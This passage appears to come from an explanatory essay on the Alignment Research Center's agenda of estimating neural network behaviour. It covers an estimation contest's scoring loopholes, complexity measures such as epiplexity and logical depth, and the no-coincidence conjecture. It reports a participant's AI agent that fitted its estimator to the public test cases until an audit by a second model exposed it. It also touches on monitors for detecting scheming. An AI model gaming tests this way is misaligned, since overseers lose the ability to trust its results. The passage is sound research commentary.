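Other savings are legitimate but have nothing to do with the network. For example, the organisers allow Strassen's algorithm and its relatives, which multiply large matrices with fewer multiplications than the usual method. With this kind of engineering, 504aldo reduced compute use from 37% to 25% of the budget and the score by 31%, while the estimator's accuracy stayed the same to about three digits. A ranking by score therefore reflects efficient arithmetic as well as ideas about networks.

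Programs can also fit the test cases. The grader ran each Phase 1 entry on 50 public and 50 private networks. marius_binner pointed out in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that one entry used exactly the same compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The answers for 50 networks are only 12,800 numbers, and entries may include data files, so a program could in principle recognise a public network and return a stored answer. Fitting to the test cases can also happen without a human intending it. The census describes a participant whose AI agent, running GPT-5.5, fitted its estimator to the public test cases until an audit by a second language model exposed this. The participant then restricted the agent's use of test cases.

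The reference answers are another weak point because they are averages over about a billion random inputs and so contain small random errors. A program would get zero error only by reproducing those errors, so even one that returned the exact averages would get a small positive error. Two teams worked out how many inputs the reference used, but they estimated its squared error differently, at 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reference error hardly affects ordinary entries, but it starts to matter for scores like 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which two Phase 1 entries had before the final public rescoring removed them. The census found no technical explanation for either.

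The organisers' main protection is to rerun selected entries on new networks generated from private random seeds. Only this rerun counts for the prizes, and AIcrowd chooses enough networks to tell close results apart. Entries that rely on stored answers or overfit to particular networks should fail the rerun. The rerun would not correct for a faulty counter, so the organisers also planned to fix the reported bugs and score the affected entries again before the Phase 2 selection.

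### What someone has to know to beat sampling

The argument that beating sampling shows understanding is roughly as follows. Sampling only requires running a network. If a method has much lower error at equal compute, even on networks nobody had seen when the method was written, luck can't explain the difference, so the method must be using some regularity that sampling ignores.

That seems right, but the regularity may have little to do with how the network works. Suppose someone wants the average of x² for x between 0 and 1, which is 1/3. Ten random points give an expected squared error of about 0.009. The midpoints of ten equal intervals give 0.3325, with a squared error of 0.0000007, which is roughly 13,000 times smaller. Choosing the midpoints requires knowing only that the function is smooth, not how it is computed. The grid of 66,048 directions applies the same idea in 256 dimensions,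 where the gain is much smaller, about a factor of three by Team Puffi's measurements.

ARC's principle excludes such methods by requiring a mechanistic estimate, but that requirement has no formal definition and the contest doesn't impose it. Instead, ARC awards a separate prize at its discretion, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer it for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, performance engineering and indecipherable code. The separate prize is sensible, and by offering it ARC in effect concedes that the score alone doesn't measure understanding.

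A precomputed answer is the other obvious counterexample. The rerun rules out stored answers for particular networks, but a stored constant that works for nearly all random networks still passes. One Phase 1 entrant found that multiplying a basic analytic estimate by 0.992 reduced the squared error about threefold. Others found nearly the same number, and nobody has derived it.

504aldo's entry contains a more important example. Tracking all the fourth-order cumulants would have used nearly the whole compute budget, so the program replaces most of them with the covariances, multiplied by one fitted number per layer. This halved the error. 504aldo calls the reason an open question and labels Claude's explanation as not validated. When another participant tried to test the rule, it seemed to hold almost perfectly in the first layer and hardly at all in the last. 504aldo replied that the participant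 had measured a different quantity, so the result didn't contradict the rule. The rule is a real regularity that works on networks outside the eight used to fit it. But people know that it holds without knowing why, as with most of what they learn from sampling.

An estimate can also be accurate because its errors cancel. The 23-fold team tried three more careful formulas for how ReLU changes covariances. All three made the final estimate worse, and the theoretically exact one was the worst. Another participant, trim_qewas, replaced the estimated variances inside a tuned analytic method with the true ones, and the error became 8.5 times larger. When errors cancel, a low error in the last layer is poor evidence that the method is right about the layers before it, though this may not matter to someone who only wants the average output. The contest software also reports the error over all layers,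 but uses it only to break ties. Giving it more weight would be an easy way to make a good score harder to get by accident.

A better check is to change the inputs or the quantity being estimated. The fixed grid relies on inputs being equally likely to point in every direction, so there is no reason to expect it to work on photographs, for example. Cumulant propagation starts from the means and covariances of the inputs, so it can at least start from different means and covariances. Wu and colleagues also used the same calculation to estimate the probability of rare events that a grid of this size would mostly miss. If a method can estimate several kinds of quantity from one analysis of the weights, that is stronger evidence that it captures how the network behaves than a very precise estimate of a single average.

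Failing to beat sampling doesn't show that an explanation is missing either, because for some computations even the best mechanistic estimator can't beat it by the margin ARC had conjectured. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always achieve a finite "cumulative squared error", which is the total of its squared errors over ever larger compute budgets. Sampling's total is infinite, because its squared error with N samples is proportional to 1/N and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A finite total corresponds to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. It also reports that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model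 found the counterexample and the disproof while working with ARC. The disproof doesn't affect ARC's original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling.

### Whether a person has to understand it

ARC's answer to much of this is that it doesn't need human understanding. In the pipeline it hopes for, software writes the advice during training, and the estimator's predicted probability of catastrophic failure guides further training, so nobody reads an explanation. If the estimate is reliable, a person who understood the advice would add nothing.

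ARC encouraged contest entrants to use language models and didn't require them to understand the resulting code, though it wasn't sure whether it could learn anything general from entries written mainly by AI. 504aldo says that Claude wrote every line of the estimator, while 504aldo chose the directions and read the results.

This position is coherent, but it depends heavily on the estimate being reliable. For a random network, we can check the estimate against a billion runs. For a failure that nobody has ever seen, there is no such reference, so we need other grounds for trusting the estimator. A proof that it works would be enough. Without one, people would want to know why it works, and the fitted constants show that an estimator can score well without our knowing why.

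Readable explanations also show other people where to look for improvements, which a leaderboard score can't do. 504aldo published a breakdown of where the estimator uses its compute, along with 25 ideas that had failed. A participant ranked around 80th used the breakdown to decide what to work on, changed one line and lowered the score by 3.5%.

Anthropic has moved towards judging explanations by their uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that its interpretability team is shifting its main focus from explaining networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Full accounts of a model's mechanisms have been hard to obtain. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, although the team doesn't consider them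 reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The natural score for such a tool is how many problems it catches and how many false alarms it raises. This score is easy to interpret and doesn't require agreement on what an explanation is, but it measures performance only on the kinds of problem that someone thought to test. That weakness led ARC to look for an alternative, and its estimators are meant to cover the other kinds. So far the best of them work on random networks, while Anthropic's monitors run on models that people use every day.

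## Counting the cost of finding an explanation

AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Its training code and a random seed determine all its weights, so together they are a short, exact explanation of the network. This explanation is almost useless, though, because using it means repeating the training.

Suppose, for illustration, that the code and the seed take 100,000 bits, the network has 25 million weights of 32 bits each, and training took 10²² operations. The code is 8,000 times shorter than a full list of the weights, so it scores extremely well on length alone. But if an explanation has to give its answer within 10¹⁵ operations, the code is worthless, because it can complete only a ten-millionth of the training within that limit.

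### Measures that count time as well as length

Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest possible value of |p| + log₂ t(p),

where p is a program that prints x, |p| is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. For AlphaZero, repeating the training adds log₂ 10²², or 73 bits, to the 100,000. The list of weights still takes 800 million bits, so Levin's measure prefers the code almost as strongly as pure length does.

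The logarithm makes more sense as a measure of search effort. One way to find a program is to run all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time. This search completes a program p after about 2^|p| × t(p) steps, and the logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t(p). For AlphaZero's code, which people wrote rather than found by blind search, it would take about 2^100,073 steps.

Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is within a few bits of the shortest such program. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Random digits are also shallow because their shortest program essentially contains the digits and prints them. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, at around 10²² operations, unless some equally short program can produce them faster. But depth is a property of the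 weights, so it doesn't measure how good a particular explanation of them is.

Sophistication is meant to separate the pattern in a string from its accidental details. It is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. For random digits, "all strings of this length" is such a set, so their sophistication is close to zero. For AlphaZero's weights, one suitable set is everything that the training code can produce from some seed, so the sophistication is at most about 100,000 bits, which again doesn't count the time needed to run the code. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that nobody can prove, for any particular string, that its sophistication exceeds a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

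Finzi and colleagues propose a measure with a time limit T, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from a two-part code for random data X. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among the programs that can both generate data and calculate the probability of any given data within time T. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the number of bits of structure. The other term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that still look random.

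To apply this to AlphaZero, let X be a huge collection of its games. If T is long enough to repeat the training, P* can contain the training code, and the epiplexity is at most about 100,000 bits. If T is long enough to run the network but not to train it, P* has to store what the network learned, which could take hundreds of millions of bits. The collection has to be huge because, with only a dozen games, storing the network would add more bits than it saved. With a limited T, epiplexity therefore distinguishes AlphaZero's training code from the result of running it. Logical depth does too, but it measures the difference in running time, not bits of structure.

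### Quick to use, impossible to find

Epiplexity limits the time for using P*, but not the time for finding it, and these times can differ greatly. With AlphaZero, the short description existed before the weights did, and all the computation goes into using it. A pseudorandom generator is the opposite case. It stretches a seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that look random. Anyone who has the generator and the seed can reproduce those bits in a fraction of a second, so their Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's version of it are both tiny. Someone who has only the output might have to try around 2²⁵⁶ seeds to find the right one.

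Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of such a generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for anyone limited to polynomial time (roughly, a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length). That seems right for a reader without the seed. But the result depends on averaging over seeds, so one program has to do well on all of them. For a single fixed output, P* could contain the seed, and the score would not include the difficulty of finding it.

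A measurement can also unintentionally reflect the compute needed to find an explanation. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of 64 cells that switch on and off according to a rule about their neighbours. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything. With rule 54, they kept improving as compute increased, which indicates a lot of learnable structure. With rule 30, they learned nothing, and the paper reports maximal entropy and no epiplexity.

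But the models received the starting row, and a program of a few lines can compute the result exactly in 48 × 64, or 3,072, cell updates, which is far less work than running a language model. By the definition, rule 30 should therefore have almost no entropy. The experiment showed only that training didn't find the short program.

Estimating epiplexity takes compute too. The quick method adds up how far the loss on each new piece of training data lies above the final loss. If the excess averages 0.1 bits per token over a billion tokens, the network has absorbed about 100 million bits. A more rigorous method, in which a second network learns from data generated by the first, typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives lower figures. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) studies an approximation that gradient descent can optimise directly. For a fixed total amount of variation, its value is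 higher when the variation is spread more evenly across directions. Random noise is also spread evenly, so a high value wouldn't by itself show that anyone had found structure.

### What a million attempts cost

Searching through more explanations takes more compute and also makes it more likely that one will pass a test by chance. Suppose an explanation passes only if it matches 20 bits, which an irrelevant explanation does about one time in a million. Passing is good evidence for an explanation if it is the only one tried. But if someone tries 2²⁰ irrelevant explanations, one will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Hilton makes the same point about coincidences in general. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each ought to happen 1% of the time, about ten of them will happen for no reason.

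The explanation's own length offsets the savings that a search finds by chance, provided the code was fixed before the search began and the length includes everything the search varied. Naming one of 2²⁰ candidates takes 20 bits, which cancels the 20 bits that the best candidate appears to save by chance. This holds even for a search through every possible program, because a code fixed in advance can greatly shorten only a tiny share of random strings.

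Description length doesn't account for the search when the search varies something that the score leaves out. For example, a researcher might try many random seeds, reference classes or hand-set coefficients and report only the best result. The missing bits are often few, because they grow only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Picking the best of 1,000 sparse autoencoders adds ten bits, which is negligible next to the 101 million bits of even the smaller GPT-2 dictionary. But compute grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so this search takes 1,000 times as much compute as training one autoencoder.

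A score such as squared error does not account for how many explanations were tried before one was chosen. The simplest remedy is to give the chosen explanation a new test. An irrelevant explanation that passed one 20-bit test by luck has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing another, no matter how long the search that found it.

Published searches have used a lot of compute, but not out of proportion to the models. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, an amount available to the company that trained the model. The autoencoders describe activations, though, so calculating the model's accuracy from those descriptions still requires running the rest of the network. Choosing an autoencoder by description length, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, takes additional compute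 because it requires training one for every combination of width and sparsity being compared.

### Explaining during training

In an early argument, ARC suggested that finding an explanation need not take longer than finding the model. If the explanation has no more parameters than the model, a blind search for it takes no longer than a blind search for the model. The same goes for step-by-step improvement, as long as each change to the model requires an equal or smaller change to the explanation.

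ARC didn't find the premise quite plausible, because of cases like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a certain correlation between cells might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. Such a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often emerges from random starting positions, so a search with as much compute as the simulation should find it too. ARC therefore found it plausible, though it had no proof, that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the model and running it.

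The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle builds this limit into the definition. Let Train be an algorithm that turns a random seed into weights, where the seed covers the starting weights and the random choice of data. For every Train there must be an algorithm Explain that turns the same seed into advice, with

Time(Explain) ≤ constant × Time(Train).

The estimator then has to match the accuracy of sampling at equal compute, on average over seeds and contexts. Because Explain has the seed, it can follow every step of training and build up the advice as the weights change. If it takes as long as training, the total compute doubles, and ARC considers the extra compute well worth using to avoid catastrophe.

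For AlphaZero, this would allow Explain about 10²² operations. Explain could meet the length limit by outputting the training code and the seed, but these wouldn't help an estimator that only has time for 10,000 runs of the network. Explain therefore has to do the slow computation once and output something the estimator can use quickly.

The definition still doesn't count everything needed to find an explanation. The constant can be any size, and if it were 100, explaining a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion. Explain may also be different for every Train, so the definition doesn't count the research needed to design it. Explain also has enough compute to run the finished network on a vast number of inputs and train a small predictor of the network's average output in each context, which only the undefined word "mechanistic" rules out.

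### Obfuscated programs and unlucky weights

ARC wants to watch training because some explanations may be impossible to recover afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with a realistic amount of time can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a neural network this way, the original network and the random choices made in the scrambling would together be a short explanation, but nobody could work it out from the finished weights. An algorithm that ran alongside the scrambling could have kept a copy of the original.

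Winer concludes that monitoring the training process is necessary for checks that hold up against an adversary. This worst-case argument doesn't show how much of a normally trained network is unreadable, since nobody designs ordinary training to hide anything.

Weights chosen to be unlucky, like those of the random function selected for its extreme average, are another worst case. If Train draws only 2²⁰ random functions of 20 bits and keeps the one with the highest average output, that average is typically about 50.24%. An estimator that has only the winning weights, and too little time to run many inputs, has no basis for any estimate other than 50%. Explain can count the attempts, and the phrase "best of 2²⁰" is enough to estimate the average to within about 0.01 percentage points.

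### The no-coincidence conjecture

A way to find explanations with little compute is useful only if explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes they do, drawing on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

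The circuits take 3n bits to 3n bits and are reversible, meaning that every output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is e^−1,024, or roughly 10^−445. One obvious way for a circuit to have this property is to flip every bit, which turns the ten final zeros into ones.

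The conjecture is that a fast checking algorithm exists which takes a circuit and a string of advice and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes it accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

"Fast" and "reasonable" both mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, accepted advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

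ARC had first tried circuits that output 1 on every input, like Hilton's example with two trees. That property often isn't surprising, because many random circuits are constant. A checker could also do well by running a few random inputs and ignoring the advice.

The conjecture limits the length of the advice and the time for checking it, but not the time for finding it. If someone scrambled the circuit that flips every bit, the original circuit and the scrambling choices would be good advice, but nobody else could discover them. So even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't show that train and explain is possible. ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. It also suspects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the usual axioms of mathematics, even if it is true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence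 Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, applied the idea to neural networks. Calling something a coincidence requires a baseline in which different inputs give unrelated outputs, and not every random network provides one. In very wide ReLU networks, two inputs at right angles give signals with a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, with suitably scaled weights, the correlation falls to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets both conditions, and so does ReLU shifted down by 0.399.

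Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. As stated, this coincidence isn't rare enough. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 2^−n chance of making every output negative, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and about 37% of random networks should have none. The checker would have to accept all of those while rejecting 99% of networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this, because the expected number would then be 2^(n/2). They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

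### Compression with a time limit

The conjecture doesn't specify what advice should look like. ARC's best guess is some form of compression, where a compressed version counts only if it can rebuild the weights in time proportional to their number. That limit excludes AlphaZero's training code, which takes 10²² operations to produce 25 million weights.

The estimator would first decompress the advice and reject it if it doesn't give the right weights. But a valid compression might still contain structure that misleads the estimator, and trying every shorter program to rule this out would take far too long. ARC says it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find the compression while training finds the weights.

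In a harder variant, someone draws a program at random and the estimator receives no advice. Its estimate must still become more accurate as its compute budget grows, whatever the program. ARC expects that such an estimator would have to search for structure systematically, so the same budget would have to cover both finding the structure and using it.

### Objections to the plan

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi objects that an algorithm that searches for explanations could waste its compute. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. A search rewarded for better explanations might therefore try to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. The search could take arbitrarily longer than training, and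 might run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception.

A commenter replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem when it trains the model, since nobody tells it which facts to memorise and which to derive. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find whatever improves performance, and that the explaining algorithm has to reliably uncover scheming, which may not improve performance, without spending effort on countless other things that don't improve it.

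Christiano's 2026 position is that the advice should describe the whole model and leave unstructured details to the estimator. This removes part of the difficulty. If the model stores two facts separately, the advice can do the same, and nobody has to derive gravity unless the estimates are worse without it. But the search still has to find all the structure that affects the estimates.

Matolcsi also raises the problem that ARC's method has to be used from the start of training, while a company might reuse a base model that it trained years earlier. Matolcsi thought ARC's view was that this could make its plans unworkable, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Finding an explanation that would otherwise need little compute could then take as much as a whole new training run.

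Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle. One of his examples is the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation. When he left ARC, Matolcsi put the chance that its ambitious plan would succeed at about 0%. He says people at ARC usually put it at 10–20%.

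### Trained networks in 2026

For the network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second set of weights, Explain would have to produce the polynomial coefficients in time proportional to the length of the training record. ARC believed in 2025 that this was possible, so the remaining obstacle in this simple case was the compute needed to use the explanation, not to find it.

ARC's 2026 account of its agenda reports no complete solution for any network whose structure comes from training. Winer writes that finding good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag. The successes ARC has published since then are on random networks and similar random problems, which need no advice.
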